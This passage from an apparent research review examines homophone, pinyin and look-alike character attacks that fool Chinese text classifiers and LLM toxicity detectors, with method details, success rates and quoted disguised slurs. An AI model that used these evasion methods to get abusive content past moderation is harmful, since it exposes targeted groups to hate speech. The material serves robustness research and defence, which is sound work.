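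Attackers can also exploit this weakness with homophones. In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) adapted English attacks to Chinese and added homophones and look-alike characters. One review they attacked was 不好，有味非常刺鼻，而且还慢！("Not good, it has a very pungent smell, and it was slow too!"). BERT classified it as negative with 99% confidence. After the attack replaced 不 (bù, "not") with 部 (bù, "department") and 刺 (cì) with 词 (cí), BERT classified it as positive with 89% confidence.

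The customer still complains about slow delivery at the end of the review, but BERT probably gave more weight to 好 ("good"), which no longer had 不 ("not") in front of it. The researchers found that replacing 不 with a homophone or a look-alike often changed a negative label to a positive one.

In another example, a headline about Olympic champions ending a visit to Macau uses the single character 澳 (Ào) for Macau. After the attack replaced this character with a homophone, RoBERTa's label changed from Hong Kong and Macau politics to sports. The rest of the headline fits a sports story, so a better understanding of the context would not necessarily help. To recover the original label, the model has to connect the pronunciation "ao" with Macau.

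### Homophones against synonyms

Liu, Cai and Qi compared four ways of replacing words. They used synonyms from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their basic units of meaning; words suggested by a language model to fit the sentence; homophones (ignoring tone, judging by their examples); and look-alike characters. A fifth attack could use all four methods.

The targets were a BERT model that labelled shopping reviews as positive or negative and a RoBERTa model that sorted news by topic. The paper calls the news task "entailment", which normally means judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the task's labels are topics such as sports and finance. Each attack ranked words by their effect on the model's confidence, much as Argot did, and was tried on 500 texts per task, skipping any that the model already mislabelled.

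Four volunteers then rated 30 successful examples per attack from 1 to 5 on fluency and consistency (how well the altered text still fitted its original label). The table shows results with a filter that rejected replacements when a separate program measured too large a change in meaning.

| Replacement | Reviews: success | Reviews: consistency, fluency | News: success | News: consistency, fluency |
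|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 56.5% | 2.94, 2.69 | 75.0% | 3.10, 3.07 |
| Language model | 48.0% | 3.41, 3.70 | 75.8% | 3.20, 3.90 |
| Homophones | 49.6% | 4.44, 4.31 | 86.2% | 4.43, 3.57 |
| Look-alikes | 31.0% | 3.75, 3.31 | 59.8% | 3.90, 3.73 |
| All four | 87.5% | 3.13, 2.94 | 98.0% | 2.97, 3.43 |

On reviews, HowNet synonyms caused misclassifications more often than homophones did, but people rated the synonym versions much lower. Without the filter, both attacks succeeded more often, at rates of 81.2% for synonyms and 74.1% for homophones.

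Synonyms preserved the meaning less well than characters with unrelated meanings did. The researchers explain that BERT handles common synonyms well, so the attack usually succeeded only with distant ones. In one review, it replaced 糟糕 ("terrible") with 下乘 ("second-rate"), which is milder and sounds odd in a complaint about a phone screen. In another, it turned a customer's disappointment into utter despair. If a replacement makes a review less negative, the model's new label may be correct. A homophone makes no sense if read literally, but a reader who recognises the sound recovers the original word and its full meaning.

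On news, homophone substitution was the most successful single method and scored highest for consistency, but two other methods scored higher for fluency. One reason may be that news contains many names and technical terms, which readers can't easily recover from the sound unless they already know them.

The high ratings for homophones are surprising because, even with the filter, the attack changed more of the text than any other method, averaging 38% of a review and 50% of a news text. These are probably shares of words, since the program replaced whole words. Volunteers could give a text a high consistency score if they could still tell that it was negative, without working out every word. The paper doesn't say whether they could see the originals. With 30 examples and four volunteers, the large gap on reviews is more convincing than the small differences in fluency on news.

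Liu, Cai and Qi also attacked 1,000 training reviews and trained BERT further on the attacks that succeeded. The success rate of homophone attacks without the filter then fell from 74.1% to 40.8%, while that of synonym attacks fell only from 81.2% to 65.1%. This supports the idea that homophone attacks are easier to learn from examples than attacks in general, perhaps because the same few replacements for words like 不 keep recurring. It doesn't show how well the retrained model would handle homophones it wasn't trained on.

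### A code for sound and shape

Argot chose each replacement by sound or by shape, even though a character similar in both is usually easier to recognise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two in *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*. Their program, ISSC, converts each character into an eleven-symbol code. Four symbols represent its sound, including the tone, and seven represent its shape, including the layout, the strokes at its four corners and the number of strokes.

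Here are the codes for two characters that are both pronounced wù:

| Character | Sound | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 骛 ("to rush about") | 5J04 | 218127C |
| 鹜 ("duck") | 5J04 | 218127E |

Only the last symbol differs, because 骛 has 12 strokes (C) and 鹜 has 14 (E). To compare two characters, the program finds the longest run of symbols shared by their sound codes, then does the same for their shape codes. Here the run covers all four symbols of the sound code and six of the seven in the shape code, so 鹜 is a very close match. For 骛, Argot proposed 凳 (dèng, "stool") by shape or 物 (wù, "thing") by sound.

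The measure is flawed because it depends on where two shape codes differ as well as how much. Two codes share a run of six symbols if they differ only in the last symbol, but a run of three if they differ only in the middle one. A small difference in one corner of a character can therefore count for more than a difference of several strokes.

ISSC also searches differently. Argot and most other attacks rank the words and work through them in order, but the effect of changing one word can depend on which others have already changed. ISSC instead keeps 40 altered versions of a text and improves them over up to 30 rounds:

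1. It starts by replacing one random word in each version.
2. It scores each version. The score rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and the program deducts points if many other versions are nearly the same.
3. It makes five copies of each of the best 20 versions, changes another random word in most of the copies, and keeps the best copy of each.
4. It moves the other 20 versions closer to the best one found so far by copying some of its words.
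5. It stops as soon as the best version fools the classifier, and otherwise goes back to step 2.

ISSC uses what the researchers call an immune algorithm, named after the way the body selects and multiplies useful antibodies. In tests on five datasets, with 500 texts from each, ISSC succeeded 97.3% of the time on average and changed 12.3% of the characters. The researchers' own version of Argot succeeded 94.7% of the time and changed 14.9%. But ISSC needed an average of 3,707 queries per text, compared with 221 for Argot.

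The search seems to explain most of ISSC's advantage. When the researchers kept the sound-shape code but ranked words by deletion, the attack on BERT did slightly worse than Argot:

| Attack on BERT | News: success | News: characters changed | Reviews: success | Reviews: characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-shape code, ranking by deletion | 87.9% | 22.3% | 88.3% | 23.2% |
| Argot | 89.4% | 18.7% | 90.4% | 19.4% |
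| Sound-shape code, immune search (ISSC) | 93.5% | 13.9% | 96.2% | 13.4% |

The sound-shape code might still produce text that people find easier to read, as its researchers intended. They measured this only with automatic similarity and fluency scores, without human ratings. They also didn't test the sound part separately, so the contribution of homophones is unknown.

### BERT against the older models

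Wang, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on both generations of classifiers, so their study is the most useful for comparing them. The last two columns below come from a separate test, in which they altered reviews to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and then tested the other models on the same altered reviews.

| Model | News: success, characters changed | Reviews: success, characters changed | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on reviews altered for DistilBERT |
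|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100%, 8.5% | 99.8%, 6.7% | 89.8% | 68.7% |
| LSTM | 93.0%, 7.6% | 99.3%, 5.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| BERT | 93.5%, 13.9% | 96.2%, 13.4% | 95.5% | 80.0% |
| RoBERTa | 99.0%, 12.4% | 96.7%, 14.9% | 95.8% | 85.2% |

An attacker with thousands of queries could fool all four models nearly every time. BERT's main advantage was that the attack had to change 1.6 to 2.4 times as many characters as for the CNN and LSTM. The extra wrong characters make a text harder to read, which could make some attacks useless in practice.

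Pretraining may not be the only reason BERT was harder to fool, however. The CNN and LSTM in this study were word-based, whereas BERT is character-based. In Argot's original black-box tests on reviews, attacks on character-based CNNs and LSTMs without BERT's kind of pretraining needed about one and a half times as many changes as attacks on word-based ones. The study didn't include a character-based CNN, which would have been a better comparison.

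The test with reviews altered for DistilBERT also favours the pretrained models, but by less. Accuracy fell by 24% of its original value for the CNN, 18% for the LSTM, 16% for BERT and 11% for RoBERTa. These reviews should have been especially hard for BERT and RoBERTa, which resemble DistilBERT more than the older models do, so the test may understate their advantage. It is also closer to a spammer's position, because the attacker couldn't query the final target. (When the researchers gave GPT-4, a large language model, 100 news texts altered to fool BERT, it mislabelled 20.)

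The two tests suggest that pretrained models resist these attacks somewhat better than older models, but not well enough to stop an attacker who can make many queries. None of the studies here tested attacks on RoCBert, a Chinese model pretrained specifically to resist altered characters.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not test PGAS, their attack on characters with several readings, on any BERT-type model, so it doesn't help with this question. When a character has more than two readings, PGAS assigns the one whose vector is furthest from that of the original reading. The researchers report that all 2,000 altered texts stayed very close to the originals on a standard measure of distance between words, which is unsurprising because the written characters never changed.

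### Homophones on their own

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, report much lower success rates. Their program, CMAttack, chooses among replacements based on sound, shape and meaning. It succeeded 33.2% to 65.8% of the time against BERT and RoBERTa, and changed 15% to 18% of the text.

This study also tested homophones separately against BERT and compared them with an unusual variant that adds the end of the syllable in Latin letters, such as 步u (bù) for 不 or 放ang (fàng) for 方 (fāng).

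| Texts | BERT: homophones only | BERT: homophones with added letters | BERT: full attack | RoBERTa: full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | 34.1% | 35.3% | 63.7% | 59.6% |
| Hotel reviews | 41.0% | 41.8% | 65.8% | 62.3% |
| Spam messages | 13.0% | 14.6% | 34.6% | 33.2% |
| News | 17.4% | 18.7% | 44.2% | 42.7% |

Homophones alone achieved between 38% and 62% of the full attack's success rate on BERT. The figure was particularly low for spam, possibly because the messages averaged only six words, which left few places to make changes. Another possible reason is that spam often has several obvious signs, and disguising one leaves the others.

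The added letters hardly increased the success rate, but they reduced the share of text the attack had to change, from 16.1% to 11.3% for hotel reviews. The letters might help readers by confirming the sound, or they might just look strange, but the study has no separate ratings for them.

The full attack lowered people's accuracy in labelling the texts by only 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, while BERT's accuracy on shopping reviews fell from 93.7% to 34.0%. As in the Argot study, people can choose the right label without recovering the altered words.

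### Why the success rates don't match

The switch to BERT and RoBERTa can't explain most of the gap between Argot's original success rates of 94% to nearly 100% and CMAttack's 33% to 66%. The ISSC study's version of Argot succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time against those two models.

Even the same attack can have very different results in different studies. These are the figures for the *Expanding Scope* attack against BERT, from the original paper and from the two later studies that ran it for comparison:

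| Who ran it | Texts | Success | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Cai and Qi, without filter | Shopping reviews | 96.0% | 41.1% |
| Liu, Cai and Qi, with filter | Shopping reviews | 87.5% | 31.7% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Shopping reviews | 92.7% | 37.4% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Hotel reviews | 97.0% | 9.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Shopping reviews | 59.1% | 17.5% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Hotel reviews | 62.3% | 15.2% |

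On shopping reviews, the lower success rate came with much less change to the text, so a tighter limit on changes could plausibly explain it. But on hotel reviews, the attack changed less of the text in the test where it succeeded 97.0% of the time than in the one where it succeeded 62.3% of the time. The researchers may have used different reviews or tried different numbers of replacements per word. Those behind both later studies were also promoting their own attacks, so they had no strong reason to optimise this one.

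An experiment has to control at least five factors to show that one attack is better than another or that one model is more robust.

Comparisons of attacks should use the same texts and the same trained copy of the target model. A comparison of BERT with older models should include a character-based CNN or LSTM. The success rate should count only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

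Comparing attacks fairly also requires giving them the same query budget. With a limit of 200 queries, ISSC would have little more than one round to improve its versions of a text, while Argot could finish many of its attacks. A spammer may realistically have closer to ten queries, and none of these studies tested a budget that small.

A common limit on the share of characters changed is just as important. It would be more informative to report how many texts each attack can get misclassified while changing at most 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters, and to count the rest as failures. Averages over successful attacks alone hide cases like ISSC's attack on RoBERTa with shopping reviews, which succeeded 95% of the time but changed a third of the characters. Comparisons must also use the same unit, since changing one character in a four-character word could count as one changed character or one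 changed word.

Attacks being compared should follow the same matching rule. Two attacks described as using homophones can have very different candidate sets if one ignores tone, merges sounds or adds Latin letters. To measure the effect of sound-based substitutions, researchers should report results for exact homophones, near-homophones and pinyin separately from those for changes based on shape or meaning.

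Finally, the test needs readers who haven't seen the originals. The 2020 study by Wang, Li and colleagues came closer to this than most. Ten students labelled a mixture of 50 normal and 50 altered texts, and were right 84% of the time on the normal ones and 80% on the altered ones. But they had only two labels to choose from, so guessing would have given 50%. In a stricter test, readers would write down the original words, and an attack would count as successful only if they could do so.

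## Toxicity detection by language models under generated substitutions, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, several research groups tested whether large language models can recognise insults and hate speech written with homophones or pinyin. Most altered every post in a test set once, by a fixed rule, instead of trying replacements until the label changed. They then compared the model's scores on the original and altered posts.

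Taking substitutions from a dictionary gives every model the same altered posts, which makes the models easier to compare. It also more closely matches the situation of someone who disguises an insult without seeing a model's confidence score. But a person would choose replacements more carefully, and Guo and colleagues, who collected posts from real users, object to relying on generated ones.

The large language models in these tests came out between November 2022 and January 2025, so the leading models of 2026 might handle substitutions much better.

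### Why a fall in F1 is not a success rate

Many of these tests use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts. On a test set with equal numbers of each, random guessing gives about 0.50.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of 1,000 offensive posts and 80% of 1,000 inoffensive posts, for a macro-F1 of 0.80. After the researchers add homophones, it catches only 650 of the offensive posts but still classifies 800 of the inoffensive ones correctly. Macro-F1 falls by only 10%, to 0.72, but the model misses 150 (19%) of the 800 offensive posts it used to catch.

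Macro-F1 would also fall to 0.72 if the model still caught 800 offensive posts but cleared only 650 of the inoffensive ones. In that case, the homophones would have caused false alarms without helping insults get past the filter.

Changes can also partly cancel out. If a model used to catch 800 posts, and 200 of those now escape while it catches 50 that it used to miss, it now catches 650. The attack success rate is 25% (200 of 800), but the number of posts caught has fallen by only 19%.

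### ToxiCloakCN

Xiao and colleagues built ToxiCloakCN from ToxiCN, a 2023 collection of about 12,000 posts from sites such as the forum Tieba. They picked 2,293 offensive posts that contained at least one word from ToxiCN's list of offensive terms. They added 2,289 inoffensive posts, preferring ones that contained a listed word, so that a model can't do well just by detecting those words. Race was the most common topic (1,769 posts), followed by gender (1,229), LGBTQ+ people (913) and regions of China (671).

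They then replaced 30% of the characters in every post, offensive or not, with homophones from the dictionary of JioNLP, a Chinese text-processing toolkit. They don't state the matching rule, but some replacements differ in tone from the original, such as 号 (hào) for 好 (hǎo, "good"). Others are exact homophones, such as 肽键 (tàijiàn, "peptide bond") for 太贱 (tài jiàn, "so despicable").

The researchers tested GPT-4o as it was. They first trained three smaller language models on COLD, an older collection of 37,000 Chinese posts about race, gender and region. They also tested COLDetector, a BERT classifier trained on the same collection. These are the macro-F1 scores, with instructions in Chinese for the language models:

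| Model | Released | Original posts | Posts with homophones | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 2022 | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.022 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | March 2024 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.031 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | April 2024 | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.069 |

GPT-4o's score fell the most in absolute terms, but it was still higher on the altered posts than any other model's score on the originals. The smaller models' scores had less room to fall because they started closer to 0.50, the score expected from guessing. COLDetector lost 34% of its margin above 0.50, GPT-4o lost 23%, and the other three models lost 12% to 16%.

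These scores don't show how many offensive posts went undetected. If GPT-4o was at first equally accurate on offensive and inoffensive posts, and its score fell only because it missed more offensive ones, it would have missed about 17% of the offensive posts it used to catch. If its score fell because it wrongly flagged more inoffensive posts, that figure could be close to zero.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a simple word list, which scored 0.300 on the original posts and 0.003 on the altered ones. Flagging nothing would give a normal macro-F1 of about 0.33, so a score of 0.003 on that measure would mean the list got nearly every post wrong. The researchers may have used a different measure for the word list.

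English instructions also lowered GPT-4o's score on the original posts to 0.764, a loss of 0.032, which is nearly half the loss from homophones. Researchers who tested only one prompt could easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen prompt for a weakness against substitutions.

### What GPT-4o made of the altered posts

Xiao and colleagues suggest that homophones impair language models by disrupting the word sequences the models learned to predict. They did not test this directly, but compared GPT-4o's explanations of several posts with those of two students who regularly used Chinese social media.

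A correct label doesn't prove that a model decoded the substitution. In one altered post, the writer claimed to have reported and publicly attacked someone, and ended with a sexist insult. GPT-4o labelled the post offensive because it took the disguised insult for a personal attack, but it didn't explain what the insult meant. It also mistook 家爆 for 家暴 (jiābào, "domestic violence"), a word that wasn't in the original. The students reconstructed the sentence.

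A model can recover the original character and still mislabel a post. One post said that 奇趣蛋 ("surprise eggs", a slur for overweight women) had better roll around, with 号 in place of 好. GPT-4o corrected 号 to 好 when it quoted the post, but it took the sentence for a joke about a toy. The substitution had left the slur unchanged, so GPT-4o would probably have misread the original post too.

The smaller models' results changed less on insults about regions than on other topics. Xiao and colleagues suggest that COLD may contain little material about regional bias, so the models were poor at detecting it even without homophones. That explanation is doubtful, since region is one of COLD's three main topics.

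### Pinyin in the prompt

A homophone has the same pinyin as the original, so giving a model the pinyin might help it recover the word. Xiao and colleagues tested this with six prompts. The instructions were in Chinese or English, and the model received the characters, the pinyin or both. The smaller models had training with each kind of prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores on posts with homophones:

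| Model and language of instructions | Characters | Pinyin | Characters and pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Chinese | 0.669 | 0.613 | 0.651 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, Chinese | 0.669 | 0.613 | 0.649 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Chinese | 0.666 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.709 | 0.649 | 0.719 |

The researchers conclude that adding pinyin lowered every model's performance. They argue that language models recognise pinyin but have a poor grasp of pronunciation, and that the pinyin confused the models because they didn't link it to the original phrase.

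The researchers' conclusion fits the three smaller models when the instructions were in Chinese, but with English instructions, adding pinyin changed their scores by no more than 0.004. GPT-4o improved slightly in both languages, by 0.014 and 0.010, which contradicts the conclusion.

GPT-4o's gains are too small to show that pinyin helped. Its scores with pinyin alone give a rough idea of how much the results can vary. If the pinyin has no tone marks, a post and its homophone version should produce almost the same input. The three smaller models got identical scores on both versions, but GPT-4o's score fell from 0.741 to 0.723 with Chinese instructions and from 0.678 to 0.649 with English ones. Both drops are larger than the apparent gain from adding pinyin. Either GPT-4o's answers varied between runs or the software converted some of the replacement characters to the wrong pinyin.

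Pinyin also lowered GPT-4o's score on the original posts, from 0.796 to 0.763 with Chinese instructions. If both changes are real, adding pinyin to every post would help overall only if more than about 70% of posts contained this many homophones (0.033 ÷ (0.033 + 0.014)). A platform would do better to add it only to posts that already look altered.

### Altering only the toxic words

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) targeted the substitutions more precisely by having GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic words in 2,533 toxic posts from ToxiCN. Reviewers judged 98.6% of its choices correct. A program then made eight altered versions of each post, one for each kind of change in the researchers' classification.

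Three of the eight kinds are based on sound:

- **Full pinyin**, such as "nie chu" for 孽畜 (nièchù, "vile beast").
- **Pinyin initials**, such as "bz" for 婊子 (biǎozi, "whore").
- **Homophones**, such as 外挂列早 for 歪瓜裂枣 (wāiguā-lièzǎo, an insult for ugly people). The first two characters have different tones from the originals.

The other five are look-alike characters, split characters, traditional characters, shuffled characters and emoji.

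Four native speakers rated the readability of the altered posts from 1 to 5. Full pinyin averaged 4.4, homophones 4.2 and initials 3.5. Initials probably scored lower because they are ambiguous. For example, "sr" could mean 杀人 (shārén, "to kill someone") or 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday"). The raters also checked the words GPT-4o-mini had picked from the original posts, so they may have already known what the altered posts meant.

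The researchers discarded posts that scored below 3, which removed fewer than 1% and left 20,087 of a possible 20,264. On average, the program changed 28% of the characters in a post, about the same as in ToxiCloakCN, but its changes fell on the words that made the post toxic.

Yang and colleagues report the detection rate, which is a model's recall on toxic posts. The table shows the results with Chinese instructions.

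| Model | Released | Original posts | Full pinyin | Initials | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 81.3% | 88.6% | 55.7% | 49.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | May 2024 | 90.6% | 82.1% | 69.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 85.5% | 75.8% | 50.5% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4-Air | 2024 | 89.5% | 86.6% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-turbo | 2024 | 90.6% | 94.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
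| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 83.1% | 74.5% | 41.7% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | January 2025 | 72.5% | 60.0% | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 91.8% | 80.7% | 57.1% | 48.6% |

On average, the models detected 86% of the original posts, 79% of posts with full pinyin, 57% with initials and 51% with homophones. Homophones were the most effective of the eight kinds of change against every model except Qwen2.5-7B, where initials were slightly more effective.

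The recall figures in the table also give a minimum for the attack success rate. DeepSeek-V3's detection rate fell by 44.1 points from 83.1%, so homophones hid at least 53% of the posts the model had detected in their original form. The minimum is 25% for Qwen-turbo and somewhere in between for the other models. These rates are high for a single attempt per post, made without feedback from the model.

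Yang and colleagues write that detection rates stayed below 60% for homophones and initials, but Qwen-turbo and Yi-1.5-9B exceeded 60% on both. Qwen-turbo's lead may partly come from a greater tendency to label posts toxic, which can't be determined from the detection rate alone.

In 2020, full pinyin was one of the most effective ways to fool character-based CNNs and LSTMs, but by 2024 most language models caught the majority of insults written this way. GPT-4o and Qwen-turbo caught more of them in pinyin than in characters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the substitution made these models more sensitive to harmful content, perhaps because writing one word in Latin letters draws attention to it.

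Newer or larger models were not reliably better at handling homophones. Yi-1.5-9B beat DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger and came out seven months later. o3-mini, which is designed to reason before answering, caught ten percentage points more of the original posts than GPT-4o but about the same share of the posts with homophones. All nine models came out within about nine months of each other, so the comparison is a poor basis for predicting how well models from 2026 perform.

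The prompt had a large effect here too. With English instructions, GPT-4o detected 77.3% of the originals but only 20.9% of the posts with homophones. With Chinese instructions, it detected 49.0% of the posts with homophones. Both prompts told the model to label a post non-toxic if its meaning was unclear and it contained no insults, so a model that couldn't decode a homophone was following instructions when it let the post through. A prompt that warned about substitutions might have produced much higher detection rates.

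### Training on a few altered posts

Yang and colleagues tested such a warning by adding ten examples of altered posts, with labels and short explanations, to the prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means that they continued its training, on 10, 20 or 40 examples. They tried this only with split characters, pinyin initials and emoji, so the results are not direct evidence about homophones. These are the results for initials:

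| Model and method | Toxic posts with initials caught | Normal posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no examples | 41.7% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ten examples in the prompt | 86.4% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 50.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ten examples in the prompt | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 20 examples | 98.8% | 32.8% |
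| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.2% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning raised detection to nearly 100%, but the model then flagged almost a third of normal posts. On a platform where 1,000 of 100,000 posts are toxic and all the toxic posts use initials, fine-tuning on ten examples would catch about 480 more toxic posts and wrongly flag about 27,600 more normal ones.

Adding examples to the prompt worked much better, giving most of the improvement in detection while raising the false-alarm rate by only 0.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini.

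Yang and colleagues still warn that both methods lead to overcorrection, because the models often misinterpreted the posts they flagged. With examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 misinterpreted 68% of the posts with initials and GPT-4o-mini misinterpreted 60%. The fine-tuned model misinterpreted 62.96%, which equals 17 out of 27, so these percentages probably come from about 30 posts each and are very rough.

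Their concern is reasonable because the normal posts in this test had no substitutions. A model could score extremely well just by treating any initials as a sign of abuse, but it would then flag someone who writes "sr" for "birthday". To detect this, the researchers would have needed to alter the normal posts too, as Xiao and colleagues did.

### HED-COLD

A much larger and more balanced training set seems to avoid this problem. In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) built HED-COLD, a set of 10,000 altered posts, from COLD. They used 7,000 for training and development, 3,587 of them offensive and 3,413 not. Since homophones appeared about equally often in both groups, a model could not learn to treat every homophone as a sign of abuse.

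The researchers made the altered posts in four steps:

1. They entered each word into Google's input method and collected up to three suggestions other than the word itself. For 废物 (fèiwù, "good-for-nothing"), these included 费物 and 飞舞 (fēiwǔ, "to flutter").
2. They replaced words in the posts with these suggestions. One post that called a person from Hunan a 蠢猪 (chǔnzhū, "stupid pig") ended up with 春竹 (chūnzhú, "spring bamboo").
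3. They rearranged some of the sentences without changing the meaning.
4. They used a language model to measure how similar each new sentence was to its original, and removed those with a score below 0.6.

The first step should produce realistic substitutions, since people who disguise words usually type them with an input method. But the researchers also used wubi, an input method based on character shape, so some replacements may not be based on sound.

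The last step may have made the test easier. The similarity program receives only the characters, so it tends to give a low score when it can't decode a homophone. Removing those sentences would leave mostly substitutions that language models already handle fairly well. People checked a random 10% of the remaining sentences and judged that 96% of these had kept their meaning and tone, but this doesn't show how many readable sentences the program had discarded.

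In training, the model first receives an original post and produces a label and an interpretation. It then receives the homophone version and learns to give the same answers. A final layer reduces the output to offensive or inoffensive. Wu and colleagues say this training teaches the model the links between spelling, sound and meaning. But it includes no pinyin, so the model may only learn that certain strings, such as 飞舞 next to an insult, mean the same as others.

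The table compares the macro-F1 of models trained on COLD alone with that of models trained on both COLD and HED-COLD. The test on ToxiCloakCN is the most useful because its posts came from a different collection and dictionary. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B came out in September 2024.

| Model | Homophones, COLD alone (Xiao and colleagues) | Homophones, COLD alone (Wu and colleagues) | Homophones, with HED-COLD | Original posts, before and after adding HED-COLD |
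|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.582 | 0.566 | 0.658 | 0.625, 0.647 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.689, 0.693 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.669 | 0.547 | 0.718 | 0.691, 0.704 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.669 | 0.650 | 0.719 | 0.700, 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | not tested | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.688, 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.693, 0.701 |

Adding HED-COLD improved every model's performance on posts with homophones without reducing it on the original posts. Wu and colleagues report gains of more than ten percentage points for Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, but the gain for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B in their table is only 6.9 points.

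The size of the gains also depends on which starting scores are right. The two groups report identical scores on the original posts for the four models both tested, but Wu and colleagues report lower starting scores on homophones for all four. The largest difference is for Mistral-7B, which scores 0.547 in Wu and colleagues' results and 0.669 in Xiao and colleagues'. Measured from Xiao and colleagues' scores, the gains for these models shrink from 6.9–17.1 points to 3.6–7.6 points, which is still a clear improvement.

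After the training, all six models scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on posts with homophones than on the originals. The altered posts may contain an extra clue, such as a difference in which words the dictionary could replace in offensive and inoffensive posts. Better decoding can't fully explain the gap, since perfect decoding would only recover the original post.

### How much of the gain comes from homophones

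On HED-COLD's own 3,000 test posts, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 rose from 0.653 to 0.876. Its F1 also rose from 0.679 to 0.848 on ordinary COLD posts, which had no added homophones, so about three-quarters of the improvement would have occurred without any better handling of homophones. The Qwen model trained on COLD alone seems to have been a weak baseline, since the much smaller BERT scored 0.785 on the ordinary posts.

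BERT started with a higher F1 than Qwen2.5-7B and gained less. Its F1 rose from 0.771 to 0.804 on altered posts and from 0.785 to 0.793 on ordinary ones, so it gained about 2.5 points more on altered posts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 5.4 points.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the Qwen2.5-7B experiment with one step of the data preparation missing each time:

| Training data | F1 on ordinary posts | F1 on altered posts |
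|---|---|---|
| COLD alone | 0.679 | 0.653 |
| Without the similarity check | 0.741 | 0.747 |
| Without homophone replacement | 0.770 | 0.803 |
| Without sentence rearrangement | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| All steps | 0.848 | 0.876 |

Without homophone replacement, the model still achieved 15.0 points of the 22.3-point gain on altered posts, and homophone replacement added the other 7.3. Removing the similarity check lowered performance even more, which suggests that training on badly altered posts can be worse than using none.

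The training helped most with posts about gender and region, where substitutions had most hurt the performance of the model trained on COLD alone. Its F1 had been 6.3 points lower on altered posts about gender than on ordinary ones, and 4.9 points lower on those about regions. After the training, it was 2.5 and 2.0 points higher. Wu and colleagues explain that people often disguise the words that name these groups, writing 蝻人 for 男人 (nánrén, "man") or 东百 for 东北 (Dōngběi, "the north-east"). The same few words recur, so a model can learn many of the common disguises from examples.

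### ChatGPT against attack programs

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the older approach of changing the most important words in each text. In *中文对抗攻击下的 ChatGPT 鲁棒性评估* ("Robustness evaluation of ChatGPT against Chinese adversarial attacks"), they ran nine Chinese attacks of this type against ChatGPT on news and sentiment classification. ChatGPT returned only a label, without a confidence score.

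The most successful of the nine attacks had a success rate of just over 40%. This is an attack success rate rather than a fall in F1, but it is not specific to homophones. Other attacks had achieved success rates of 33% to nearly 100% against BERT and RoBERTa, although with different texts and limits.

The researchers also calculated a robustness score from the success rates, and ChatGPT's was nearly 20% higher than a Chinese BERT model's. This comparison is more useful than the one across studies, and it suggests that ChatGPT was moderately harder to fool. The score is on a separate scale that the researchers designed for the study, so the difference doesn't mean that the attacks succeeded 20% less often.

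## Substitutions that real users write, and whether added pinyin helps

In most of the tests so far, a program chose the replacements from a dictionary or an input method. Guo and colleagues object that such programs, most of which match words by toneless pinyin, produce only simple, predictable substitutions, while people invent harder ones. They therefore built PCR-ToxiCN, a collection of 500 comments with real substitutions from Xiaohongshu (RedNote), and tested seven language models on it. "PCR" stands for "phonetic cloaking replacement", their term for sound-based substitution that hides an insult.

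Their examples partly support the objection. One comment reads 你跟水一样，开了也是沸物 ("You're like water: even boiled, you're just boiling stuff"). 沸物 ("boiling stuff") and 废物 ("worthless trash") are exact homophones (fèiwù), so a program could easily have found the substitution. But the writer built a sentence about water around the pun so the literal reading makes some sense. A program that replaces words in a finished post can't do this.

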